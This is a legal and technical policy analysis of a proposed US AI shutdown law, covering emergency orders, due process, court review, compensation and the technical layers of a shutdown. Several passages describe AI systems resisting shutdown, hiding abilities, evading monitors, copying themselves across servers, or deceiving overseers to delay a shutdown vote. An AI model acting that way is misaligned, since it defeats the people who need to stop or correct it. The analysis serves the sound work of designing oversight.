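| Full shutdown for three days | $600 million | $2.7 billion | 22% |
| Full shutdown to prevent a catastrophe | $600 million | $270 billion | 0.2% |

If officials think there is a 10 percent chance the alert is real, they should slow the agents down and keep investigating. At those odds, a full shutdown would have an expected benefit of $270 million, less than half its cost.

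At 30 percent, a full shutdown would be worth its cost, but slowing the agents would still be better. A shutdown costs $595 million more than slowing them and averts another $1.5 billion in harm, so it becomes the better option only at about 40 percent. Officials should compare a shutdown with the next milder measure as well as with doing nothing.

A short stop can also give investigators time to check whether the alert is real. Suppose they could find out within six hours. At the same daily cost, stopping the agents for that long would cost $50 million, and officials would extend the stop only if the danger turned out to be real. This would be worthwhile if the probability of real danger were at least about 2 percent, compared with 22 percent for an immediate three-day shutdown.

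The calculation is less reliable for catastrophes. Nobody can tell a 0.2 percent chance from a 0.02 percent chance during an emergency, and an official could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. The harm from a shutdown is also uncertain, especially if people could die because a hospital or emergency service lost a system it relied on. A law should therefore require specific evidence of how the disaster would happen, however bad it might be.

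The example also helps with setting the standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence has to be. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50 percent. That would be much too strict for a temporary slowdown that causes little disruption. It is closer to the right level for a full shutdown, though weaker evidence should be enough if many lives are at stake. The AI Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate but sets no standard of proof. It could require evidence of a credible danger for the mildest measures and stronger evidence for more disruptive ones.

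### Who should decide?

The decision is partly technical. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, lists what officials need to know before issuing an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). Blocking one account may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a public model, but stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several companies to act at once.

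| Decision-maker | Technical staff | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Relies on agencies | Intelligence reports; company data through agencies | Fast once briefed | Low; exposed to politics and lobbying |
| Homeland Security Secretary | CISA's cybersecurity staff | Company reports and subpoenas under the bill | Fast | Low; the President can dismiss the Secretary |
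| Expert agency | Can employ people who test models | Good if it examines models before an emergency | Fast if staff are on call | Depends on how easily the President can dismiss its leaders |
| Panel | Can include outside specialists | Depends on security clearances and companies' cooperation | Slower; members may disagree | High if members have fixed terms and no financial ties |
| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Mostly what the parties present | Hours to months | Highest |

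The President should arguably approve any order that would affect the whole country, because the President can coordinate the government and answers to voters. But the President is also easy to lobby. In June, at least six companies raised the Fable 5 problem with the administration within about a day, and some of them may have competed with Anthropic.

The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. That makes sense for protecting hospitals and power companies, which CISA already helps defend, but less sense for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. The government's main group for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce but would not need a finding from the center.

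O'Grady argues that the bill gives CISA too much discretion. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, warns that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. One such choice is how much disruption to accept to prevent a possible disaster, and knowing how to secure a network isn't enough to make it.

An expert agency that tested models regularly would have evidence before an emergency began. How officials use that evidence also matters. In the June shutdown, the government and Anthropic both cited the Commerce Department's testing center in their conflicting accounts, and the public could not tell which was right. A law could require the experts to sign a written finding before an order takes effect, or within hours afterward if there is no time to do so first.

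A panel would make it harder for one official to act on a whim, but it could be too slow. Colgan and colleagues write that a shutdown could fail if people don't agree quickly enough that a system is out of control. They add that a capable AI system might deceive or persuade the people responsible. A panel might be harder to fool than one official, but a system would only have to create enough doubt to delay the vote.

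Anthropic's draft bill would have a federal judge in Washington decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge has no stake in the company's success or the administration's reputation. But judges do not monitor AI systems, and preparing a case takes time. The evaluators described in the draft could supply evidence. However, Bot Mutiny reports that AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and a company that chooses its own evaluator may still prefer a lenient one.

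The draft would also tell the judge not to defer to the department or the evaluators. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026), based on a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, suggests that courts instead separate genuine national security judgments from pretexts and give weight to officials' views where they have real expertise. A judge might then trust the testing center's finding that a model had evaded its monitors, but not a Secretary's unsupported statement that the model was dangerous.

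Congress could make the approval required for an order depend on how disruptive the order would be. The Secretary could order a slowdown or a stop of a few hours based on a written technical finding, but a judge would have to approve anything longer. California has a similar rule for shutting off cell service. Officials normally need a judge's approval first but can act alone when lives are in immediate danger.

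## What hearing, court review and compensation are owed?

The Constitution lets officials stop an AI system before a hearing if the danger is urgent and the company can promptly contest the order afterward. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an immediate shutdown but would do little to guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. The government would probably not owe the company compensation for its losses.

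### When officials may act first

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The exception for emergencies goes back to *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City health officials decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had rotted and demanded the barrels in order to destroy them. When the warehouse refused, the city stopped its other deliveries. The Supreme Court held that the city did not need to hold a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterward and recover damages if the food had been sound.

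An AI developer would find it harder to recover damages. The federal statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims over officials' discretionary judgments, and an emergency order would probably count as one.

A closer comparison is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981). The law in that case requires federal officials to close all or part of a surface mine immediately if it creates an imminent danger to the public. Congress had in mind Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam of mine waste collapsed in 1972 and killed 124 people.

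A trial judge had blocked these immediate closures. One company had suffered significant losses from three closure orders that it later got overturned on appeal. The judge thought the law's criteria were too subjective, and that officials should answer a request for relief within 24 hours rather than the five days Congress allowed. The Supreme Court found the criteria specific enough and the five-day limit acceptable, and it took the three overturned orders as evidence that the review process worked. But it added that "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might lead to a different result.

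Courts decide how much process an order requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man lost his disability benefits before he got a hearing. They weigh the private interest at stake against the public interest, including the cost and delay of extra procedures. They also consider how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. The Court ruled against Eldridge, partly because he could collect back payments if he won his benefits back later.

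### How the test applies to an AI shutdown

The private interest is large, because a company covered by the AI Kill Switch Act earns at least $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model weights, so it could restart the system later, whereas Chicago's poultry was gone for good. But a company that won its case would get no back payments, and some of its customers would have moved to a competitor by then.

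Officials are probably more likely to shut down an AI model by mistake than a coal mine. Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, they can order an immediate mine closure only on the basis of a federal inspection. The AI bill requires no inspection before a shutdown. An inspector can see a crack in a dam, but deciding whether a model hid its intentions means interpreting its logs, and experts may disagree about them. A short call with the company's engineers could prevent some mistakes, since they might recognize the suspicious behavior as a known software bug.

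The bill's loose definition of lost control adds to that risk. The mining law has a more specific test, which is whether a rational person would stay near the hazard while someone fixed it. A court might still uphold the bill's wording, because the Court in *Hodel* cited earlier cases that upheld vaguer standards. One of those standards let regulators take over a savings and loan association whose management was "unsafe or unfit".

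The public interest in acting without a hearing is strongest in the first few hours. If an agent is copying itself to new servers every minute, there is no time for a hearing. Once the system is offline, the government loses little by holding one. Under the *Mathews* test, an order is therefore easy to defend in its first days but much harder to defend in its second month if the company still has not had a hearing.

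### Review under the AI Kill Switch Act, day by day

The House text sets deadlines for the company and the Secretary but not for the court. This table assumes the Secretary orders a full shutdown.

| Time since the order | What happens | What could bring the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The order takes effect | Nothing yet |
| Up to hour 48 | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider | The Secretary's agreement; the request does not suspend the order |
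| By day 7 | The Secretary's answer is due if the company asked at hour 48; silence counts as a refusal | The Secretary's agreement |
| Up to day 60 | The company may petition the D.C. Circuit, starting on the first day | A stay from the court |
| Around month 7 | The court rules, if the company filed at once and the case moves as fast as TikTok's | The ruling |
| Around month 14 | The court rules, if the company filed at once and the case moves as slowly as the Campbell power plant's | The ruling |

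The estimate of seven months comes from the challenge to the federal law against the social media app TikTok. The company and some of its users sued in May 2024, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, and the D.C. Circuit ruled seven months later, in December. The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the law took effect, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. Congress should consider setting a deadline for court review, because courts can work fast when they have one.

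A six-day shutdown could end before the Secretary had to answer. An 18-day shutdown, like the one in June 2026, would probably end before any court ruled on it, though a judge might grant a stay. A longer order could continue after the company had lost its right to appeal. If the company proved on day 70 that it had fixed the problem, the bill would give it no way to take that evidence to court. For challenges to some mining decisions, the U.S. Code allows a late petition based solely on grounds that arose after the sixtieth day. Congress could add the same exception to the bill.

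The company could hardly ignore the order while it waited, because fines of up to $20 million a day could reach $140 million in the first week.

Two Supreme Court cases suggest how long the government can make a company wait for a decision. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but ruled that the state had violated the trainer's rights because he had no assurance of a decision before the 15 days ended. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let regulators take up to 90 days to decide the case of a suspended bank president. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so people outside the agency had examined the evidence. The AI bill requires no such outside check before an order.

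The bill also does not guarantee the company a hearing on the facts behind an emergency order. The Secretary would not have to hear witnesses when reconsidering the order, and an appeals court normally works from the written record. Under the mining law, a closure order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine. An AI law could use the same deadline, with part of the hearing closed to protect security secrets.

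### When should a judge get involved?

| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge approves the order first | Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody loses service until a judge has seen the evidence | The danger continues while officials prepare their case |
| Officials act, then seek approval within hours or days | Federal wiretap law, which allows 48 hours to apply in an emergency | Officials can act at once, but a judge soon checks their reasons | A very short order may end before the judge rules |
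| A court reviews the order only on appeal | The AI Kill Switch Act | Officials can act at once and keep the order in force | The company has to sue, and may wait months |

Prior approval can be fast. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, and such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. This would work well if testers found that a model could help design a biological weapon but nobody had yet tried to use it that way, and badly if an AI agent were already inside a hospital's network.

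For that kind of emergency, court approval soon after the shutdown is the best compromise. The deadline should apply to the judge's decision, because a deadline for filing alone, as in California's cell service law, doesn't guarantee a prompt ruling. For example, a shutdown order could lapse after 72 hours unless a judge had upheld it. A busy judge might miss that deadline and so let a harmful system back online. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a judge to be on call and allowing one short extension.

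Automatic review also covers orders that the company does not want to challenge in court. A company that depends on the government for contracts or future approvals may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, even if it thinks the order is illegal. If officials, rather than the company, had to go to court, a judge would review every order that lasted past the deadline.

### Stays, secret evidence and the standard of review

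The bill does not stop the D.C. Circuit from granting a stay. A court normally considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether the challenger would suffer harm that money cannot repair without one, how a stay would affect other people, and the public interest. Judges would hesitate to let a system be switched back on after officials had called it dangerous.

The mining law is stricter, allowing a judge to suspend a closure only if doing so would not adversely affect public health or safety. That makes sense for an unstable dam, but in an AI case it might let the government defeat every request for a suspension by describing a possible catastrophe. A partial stay would often be better. For example, a court could let hospitals keep using a model with its hacking abilities disabled while the company's autonomous agents stayed offline.

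Some of the evidence may be classified, especially since the Secretary has to consult the Director of National Intelligence. Judges can read classified evidence privately, but the company then can't point out mistakes in it. In *Ralls* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. The Supreme Court avoided the problem in the TikTok case by relying only on the public record. An AI law could require an unclassified summary of the main evidence and let lawyers with security clearances see the rest.

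The bill does not specify how closely the court should check the Secretary's findings. By default, federal courts ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means checking that the agency considered the important facts and gave sensible reasons. Under the mining law, a judge must accept the agency's findings if substantial evidence supports them, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion. Anthropic's draft would let the judge decide everything afresh.

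The best standard of review depends on how long the order has lasted. In the first few days, a judge could accept a reasonable reading of incomplete evidence. To keep a system offline for months, the government should have to show that the danger is probably real. Either way, the court needs the Secretary's reasons. Mine closure orders must be written and signed, and must describe the violation, the remedy and the part of the mine they cover. The AI bill has no similar requirement, and a Secretary who refused reconsideration by not responding would give no reasons for that either.

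### Who besides the developer may be heard?

The bill lets only the company under the order appeal, although a shutdown might hurt its cloud provider, business customers or users more.

The Constitution probably doesn't guarantee customers a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, even though they might have to move, because the order was against the home and affected residents only indirectly. Customers might try to sue under the general law on challenging federal agencies, but *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984) would be an obstacle. The Court held that consumers could not challenge milk price rules because Congress had written a detailed review process for milk dealers and left consumers out.

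Free speech claims are different because users can assert their own rights. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a challenge by a group of the app's users along with the company's.

Hearing outsiders also has a practical benefit, because they may have information the court needs. A cloud provider may have logs that show whether a model left its servers, and a hospital knows how long it would need to switch to another system. Hearing thousands of customers separately would overwhelm the court, so Congress could instead let them apply for exemptions or extra time, and let one representative argue for each group.

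### Does shutting down a model restrict speech?

People use AI models to write, study and get information, so a shutdown interrupts a lot of lawful speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favors restrictions on dangerous AI, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects both the text that people create with a language model and the algorithms behind the model, but probably not the weights. Its main example on software is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a federal trial court treated the source code of an encryption program as speech.

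Mark and Scher classify limits on access to a model as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing system that can stop speech before it happens. They expect courts to allow such a system if it has enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials had to go to court and prove their case, and they could block a film only briefly before a prompt ruling. The AI Kill Switch Act would not meet those conditions, because the company has to sue and the court has no deadline. If judges treated a shutdown order like film censorship, the bill's review process would probably be unconstitutional.

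Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, partly on free speech grounds. The National Law Review (2026) reported that a magistrate judge halted enforcement 18 days later. The two sides had filed a joint motion, so the halt does not show that xAI's argument was right.

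The TikTok ruling helps the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred US companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its US operation was cut off from Chinese control. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used a moderately strict test called intermediate scrutiny. A law passes this test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. But Congress wrote that law about one named app and gave its owner months to sell. Under the AI bill, one official could take a model offline overnight, so a court might look harder at whether the order was necessary.

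The government could also argue that an order aimed at conduct does not need to pass any free speech test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York tried to close an adult bookstore because prostitution took place there. State judges blocked the closure because New York had not used the least restrictive means, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the law was about illegal use of the building and had nothing to do with books.

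This argument works well for an AI agent that breaks into a bank. It is much weaker for a chatbot that officials want to shut down because it explains how to make a poison, since the danger comes from the information itself. The Fable 5 shutdown would be harder to classify, because code is both information and a tool for breaking into computers. An AI shutdown also goes further than the closure in *Arcara*, which left the bookseller free to sell the same books elsewhere. A company whose model is offline everywhere has no other place to offer it.

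Officials who cite conduct in an order could still have another motive. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*, Justice O'Connor warned that the case would be different if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a store whose books it disliked. An AI law could make such pretexts harder to use by requiring officials to identify what the system did and by barring orders based on the opinions in its answers.

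### When is a shutdown a "taking"?

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. An AI shutdown would probably not count as such a taking, as a wartime case about gold mines shows.

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days. The country was short of copper, and the board wanted miners and equipment to move to more useful mines, but fewer miners moved than it had hoped. The order lasted until June 1945, and several owners sued for their losses. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), almost 16 years after the order, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines and the losses were a side effect of lawful regulation. The government had estimated that losing would cost it between $30 million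 and $60 million.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The order had deprived the owners of all profitable use of their mines, and the government had obtained everything it wanted from them, so he thought it made no practical difference that officials had not taken physical possession.

Possession did matter in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), where the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine by seizing and running it in 1943 to avert a national strike. Section 706 similarly provides compensation to owners when the government uses a station, but not when it closes one. Officials would probably have to pay if they took over an AI model and ran it for their own purposes, but probably not if they only switched it off.

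The developer could still ask a court to weigh the economic impact, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The economic argument is stronger for AI than it was for the gold mines, because a model can become obsolete in a year, while the gold stayed in the ground through the war and kept most of its value. However, the company could keep selling its other models, and courts are reluctant to award compensation when the government stops something dangerous.

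The government would not necessarily have to pay for an illegal shutdown either. The Court noted in *Central Eureka* that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, a court order to stop it. A developer could therefore win its case and get its model back without recovering any lost income.

### Should the government pay anyway?

Congress can choose to compensate companies even where the Constitution does not require it. A company with the minimum covered revenue would lose about $25 million in sales during an 18-day shutdown, and about $583 million if it stayed shut down for 14 months awaiting a ruling. Such losses give a company reason to delay its incident report, describe the problem as minor or fight the order. A promise of compensation would weaken that incentive.

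But compensating every company would reward carelessness. A developer that had skipped safety tests could have taxpayers cover its losses when its system failed, and would have less reason to prevent the next failure. A company with an unprofitable model might even welcome a shutdown for the compensation.

How compensation affects officials depends on whose budget pays for it. Federal agencies usually pay court judgments from a general government fund, so a mistaken order would cost DHS little. If the money came from the department's own budget, officials would think harder about the cost, but they might also hesitate when a danger was real.

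It would make more sense to compensate a developer only if a court found that the order had no reasonable basis or lasted longer than the evidence justified. Customers who did nothing wrong have a better claim, and Congress could cover a limited part of what hospitals and other essential services spend on switching systems. It could also copy a cheaper provision from the mining law, which lets the agency or the court order either side to pay the other's legal costs.

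## Can an AI model be shut down on command, and what else would stop?

A developer can shut down a model that runs only on servers it controls. Anthropic did this worldwide in less than five hours in June 2026. Once other people have copies of a model's weights, nobody can reliably shut it down. A shutdown also stops harmless uses, because a hospital and a criminal may be using the same model at the same moment.

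### The layers an order could act on

A request to a hosted model passes through several layers of software and equipment, often run by different companies. The times in this table are rough estimates for companies that have prepared.

| Layer | Who controls it | Time to cut it off | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | The developer, or a company that resells the model | Minutes | All other accounts, including new ones the same person opens |
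| API | The developer, and any cloud provider that sells access | Minutes | The developer's internal use, and tasks already under way |
| Inference servers | The developer and its cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Copies in other data centers, and actions an agent has already set in motion |
| Cloud partners' copies | The cloud provider, under its contract with the developer | Hours | The developer's own service |
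| Data center | The operator of the building, and its electricity supplier | Minutes to hours, depending on backup power | Copies elsewhere |
| Stored weights | The developer, and anyone else who has a copy | Minutes | Servers that have already loaded the weights |

Suspending accounts disrupts the fewest people and is enough if the danger comes from a few known users. Closing the API cuts off every outside customer but not the developer's own staff, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's internal tests in July.

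Stopping inference goes further, but companies design online services to keep running after losing a server or even a whole data center. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that traffic may move to another region and the model may restart there. The developer therefore has to turn off the software that launches new copies and have a complete list of where the model runs. OpenAI's July shutdown left one related model running for four days.

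An agent's actions can also continue after the agent stops. Suppose a company's AI agent schedules 200 payments for midnight and the developer stops inference at 11 p.m. The agent can't plan anything else, but the bank's computers will still make the payments unless someone cancels them. A-Team Insight recommends being ready to revoke an agent's login credentials, freeze its queued tasks and block its access to other software. The company using the agent often controls the credentials, tasks and access, so an order to the developer may not cover them.

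A cloud provider that sells access to a model may run its own copy. The developer can stop that copy only if the contract or the technical setup allows it. A shutdown law could require developers to secure the ability to stop such copies, or let officials send the order to the cloud provider as well.

The British amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of particular AI systems inside a data center, and would allow the whole data center to be cut off as a last resort. Stopping one system is less disruptive but harder, because someone has to know which servers it uses. Cutting off the whole data center could also interrupt banks' trading and payment systems that run there.

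Locking or deleting the stored weights doesn't stop a model that is already running, because its servers have loaded their own copies into memory. It only prevents a restart. Deleting the stored weights would also destroy evidence.

AI models have sometimes resisted being shut down, so the controls should be on systems that the model cannot reach.

### Open-weight models and stolen copies

The developer of an open-weight model can shut down its own hosted version and remove the download page. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down their copies too. This slows the model's spread, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep running it and pass it on.

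Officials could ask the main cloud providers to stop running a particular model. This would give them some control over the largest models, which need more chips than most people own, so many users rent chips from cloud providers. The providers would first have to recognize the model, which might mean inspecting customers' private work, and users could alter the model or move it to a provider abroad. A small model that fits on a laptop can run without a cloud provider.

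A stolen copy is even harder to stop because the thieves will try to hide it. If it is on a rented server in the United States, the provider can cut it off once someone finds it. If a foreign spy agency is running it on its own computers, no US order will have any effect, so the only dependable protection is to prevent the theft.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview published by his office that his bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies. That is a good reason to start with hosted models. But a shutdown power limited to hosted models will become less useful if open-weight models become equally capable, and customers who fear a shutdown have a reason to switch to them.

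### How grid operators cut power on purpose

Load shedding, in which grid operators cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power, is a useful model for a planned partial shutdown. Electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second. When demand gets too far ahead, the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Load shedding prevents this by reducing demand.

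In most of Texas, the grid operator ERCOT decides how much demand to cut, and local utilities decide which circuits (power lines that each serve a group of customers) to disconnect. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the federal energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability standards body NERC, explains that utilities protect circuits that serve critical users, such as hospitals, police and fire stations, water plants and people who need life-sustaining equipment at home. Utilities try to rotate the cuts among the remaining circuits so that nobody is without power for long.

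Utilities also keep some circuits in reserve for automatic cuts. Relays on these circuits disconnect at least 5 percent of demand if the frequency falls to 59.3 cycles a second, 15 percent at 58.9 and 25 percent at 58.5. The relays act in about half a second, much faster than a person could.

### What went wrong in Texas in February 2021

Early on February 15, 2021, freezing weather was knocking out power plants across Texas. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m., but plants kept failing. The grid's frequency fell so low that about 17,000 more megawatts of generation could have disconnected if it had stayed there for nine minutes. It recovered after more than four minutes. Without the cuts, the whole Texas grid might have lost power.

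The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts and lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Utilities had planned for much smaller cuts. They had to protect critical users and keep the circuits with automatic relays in reserve, so they had too few circuits left to rotate the outages among, and unprotected customers lost power for longer.

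The cuts also hit some of the facilities that supplied fuel to Texas power plants. Many of these plants burn natural gas, and gas producers need electricity to extract and process it. Operators could ask their utility to treat a gas facility as critical, but most of the production and processing facilities in the inquiry's survey did not have that protection. When utilities cut power to gas facilities, less gas reached the plants, which could then generate less electricity.

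Load shedding made the gas shortage worse by an unknown amount, but did not start it. The inquiry attributes 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production to loss of power (21.5 percent in another passage) and 58 percent to freezing and other weather problems. It could not determine how much of those power losses came from deliberate cuts and how much from storm damage to power lines. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60 percent already had them before ERCOT cut anyone off.

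Even protected customers suffered. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

After a similar freeze in 2011, investigators recommended that utilities review which gas facilities were critical. FERC and NERC list such a review among the steps that could have helped prevent the 2021 disaster. In June 2021, Texas passed a law that ordered officials to map the electricity supply chain. The law also limits critical status to gas facilities that have prepared to operate in a weather emergency.

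Shutting down an AI model could be a similar mistake. The June 2026 shutdown took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to defend computer systems. If attackers had struck in the two weeks before those organizations got it back, the order would have weakened the people best placed to stop them.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6 requires large new electricity users to be ready for disconnection. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, mainly because of the rapid growth of data centers. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call the law's remote disconnection power a "kill switch".

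The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* has three separate provisions for reducing demand:

- **Disconnection during load shedding.** Utilities must have a way to cut off any customer that connects directly to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025. They must install the necessary equipment before the customer connects. Critical industrial users and critical gas facilities are exempt.
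- **Switching to backup power.** This covers new or expanded sites above a size threshold, normally 75 megawatts, with backup generators that can meet at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used most of its other options, it can have them run the generators or use less electricity.
- **Paid reductions.** ERCOT must set up a program that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to cut their demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

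The exemption for gas facilities addresses the 2021 mistake. Installing the equipment before connection also makes sense, because a company has more reason to cooperate before it opens than afterward. An AI law could similarly require a developer to demonstrate its shutdown controls before launching a model.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has been putting the law into effect in stages. In slides from October 2025, the commission noted that ERCOT wanted data centers beside existing power plants to lose power before other customers (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025). The commission adopted a rule for such sites in 2026. The rule gives ERCOT 120 days to study a proposed site and then gives the commission 60 days to decide, according to the Texas Register.

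One of the first big tests was a 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm. On July 23, 2026, the commission ordered that the site be able to drop its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, using a physical circuit breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning when practicable. Utility Dive reported that the companies behind the project had argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thought such projects would now need enough backup power to run without the grid.

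If a data center switched to backup power, it would stop drawing from the grid, which is all the grid operator needs, but an AI model could keep running on that supply.

A data center that disconnects without warning can also harm the grid. Its equipment may switch to backup power after a brief disturbance, and suddenly losing so much demand can leave the grid with more supply than it needs. On July 9 the Texas Public Utility Commission unanimously adopted rules to keep data centers connected and avoid cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A commission staff member wrote that the danger grows with "each new large computational load" (quoted in DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Officials who cut the power to several large data centers at once to stop a model could therefore cause a blackout, and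 would need to coordinate with the grid operator first.

Texas is still adjusting its rules. In August, Abbott paused new data center connections while the state audited requests totaling 474 gigawatts, almost seven times the peak demand in the 2021 freeze. In September, the commission adopted general connection standards but dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). Those changes affect cost and timing. The commission cannot drop the duty to be ready for disconnection, because it is in the statute.

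### What stopped when Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had been "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" when it went offline. That figure probably overstates how many people relied on it, because the model had been public for only three days. The company's other models stayed online, so many customers could go back to the model they had used the week before.

Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The article doesn't name the hospitals, and there is no public evidence that the outage harmed a patient. Losing a research tool is less dangerous than losing software that helps run a hospital ward.

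The outage also alarmed governments. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and French politicians urged Europeans to support local developers such as Mistral. If foreign customers follow that advice, each use of a US shutdown power will reduce the number of systems the US can shut down later.

The June outage was an easy case in some ways. A model in use for a year would be part of many more products, and some customers would no longer have staff who could do its work by hand. An order covering all of a developer's models would also remove the obvious replacements.

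### What an AI shutdown plan would need

A shutdown law could require a register of critical uses, so that officials know in advance who a shutdown would hurt. Developers can't compile it alone, because a hospital may use a model through a software supplier, and the developer may see only the supplier's account. Officials should trace how essential services depend on AI instead of waiting for applications. Texas relied on gas companies to apply for protection from power cuts, and many never did. The register should include the people who would help end the emergency, such as security teams and grid operators. It should also be confidential, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

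Being on the register should not guarantee continued service. In a power shortage, cutting any customer helps, so a hospital can stay connected while others lose power. In an AI emergency, exempting the hospital is safe if the problem is one criminal's account, but may be unsafe if the model itself is out of control. In that case, a critical user might get a few hours' warning, or a version of the model that cannot use other software.

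Milder steps should normally come before a full shutdown. A developer could suspend the suspicious accounts, then turn off autonomous agents, then limit the model to critical users, and finally stop inference everywhere. In a fast-spreading attack, officials would have to skip some of these steps. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act establishes a "graduated response framework", but Congress would have to amend the text to require one.

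Critical users also need a fallback model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could threaten a business unless it has another system ready to take over. The fallback should preferably come from a different developer, since models from the same family may share a flaw. Staff need to test it beforehand because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. They also need to know that the second developer has enough computing power for everyone who would switch at once. Running an open-weight model on a hospital's own machines avoids the capacity problem, but officials might not be able to stop the model if it became dangerous.

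Regular drills would show whether any of this works. ERCOT canceled its winter 2020 load shedding drills because of the pandemic, a few months before it had to order the largest cuts in US history. MISO, the grid operator in the Campbell case, holds drills with its local operators every month. Another operator, the Southwest Power Pool, sends its members a test message with a specified cut each quarter, and they reply with the amount they would shed. DHS could send developers similar test orders, which would also check whether each company can tell a real order from a fake one. Once a year, a developer could switch off a small part of its service to see how long the shutdown takes and what else fails.

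A developer would also have to prove that a shutdown had worked. A public page marked "unavailable" doesn't show whether employees are still running the model. The developer could provide server records from every region where the model ran, and its cloud providers could confirm from their own records that those servers had stopped. An inspector should also check for queued tasks and related versions of the model.

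A restart needs a procedure too. ERCOT restored power in stages as plants recovered, and some large industrial customers took longer to return. A developer should first save the evidence, fix the cause and cancel any dangerous tasks still in the queue. It could then restore critical users, watch for a recurrence and gradually readmit everyone else. Anthropic restored its two models in roughly this order, but it had to negotiate each stage with the government while customers did not know when the outage would end.

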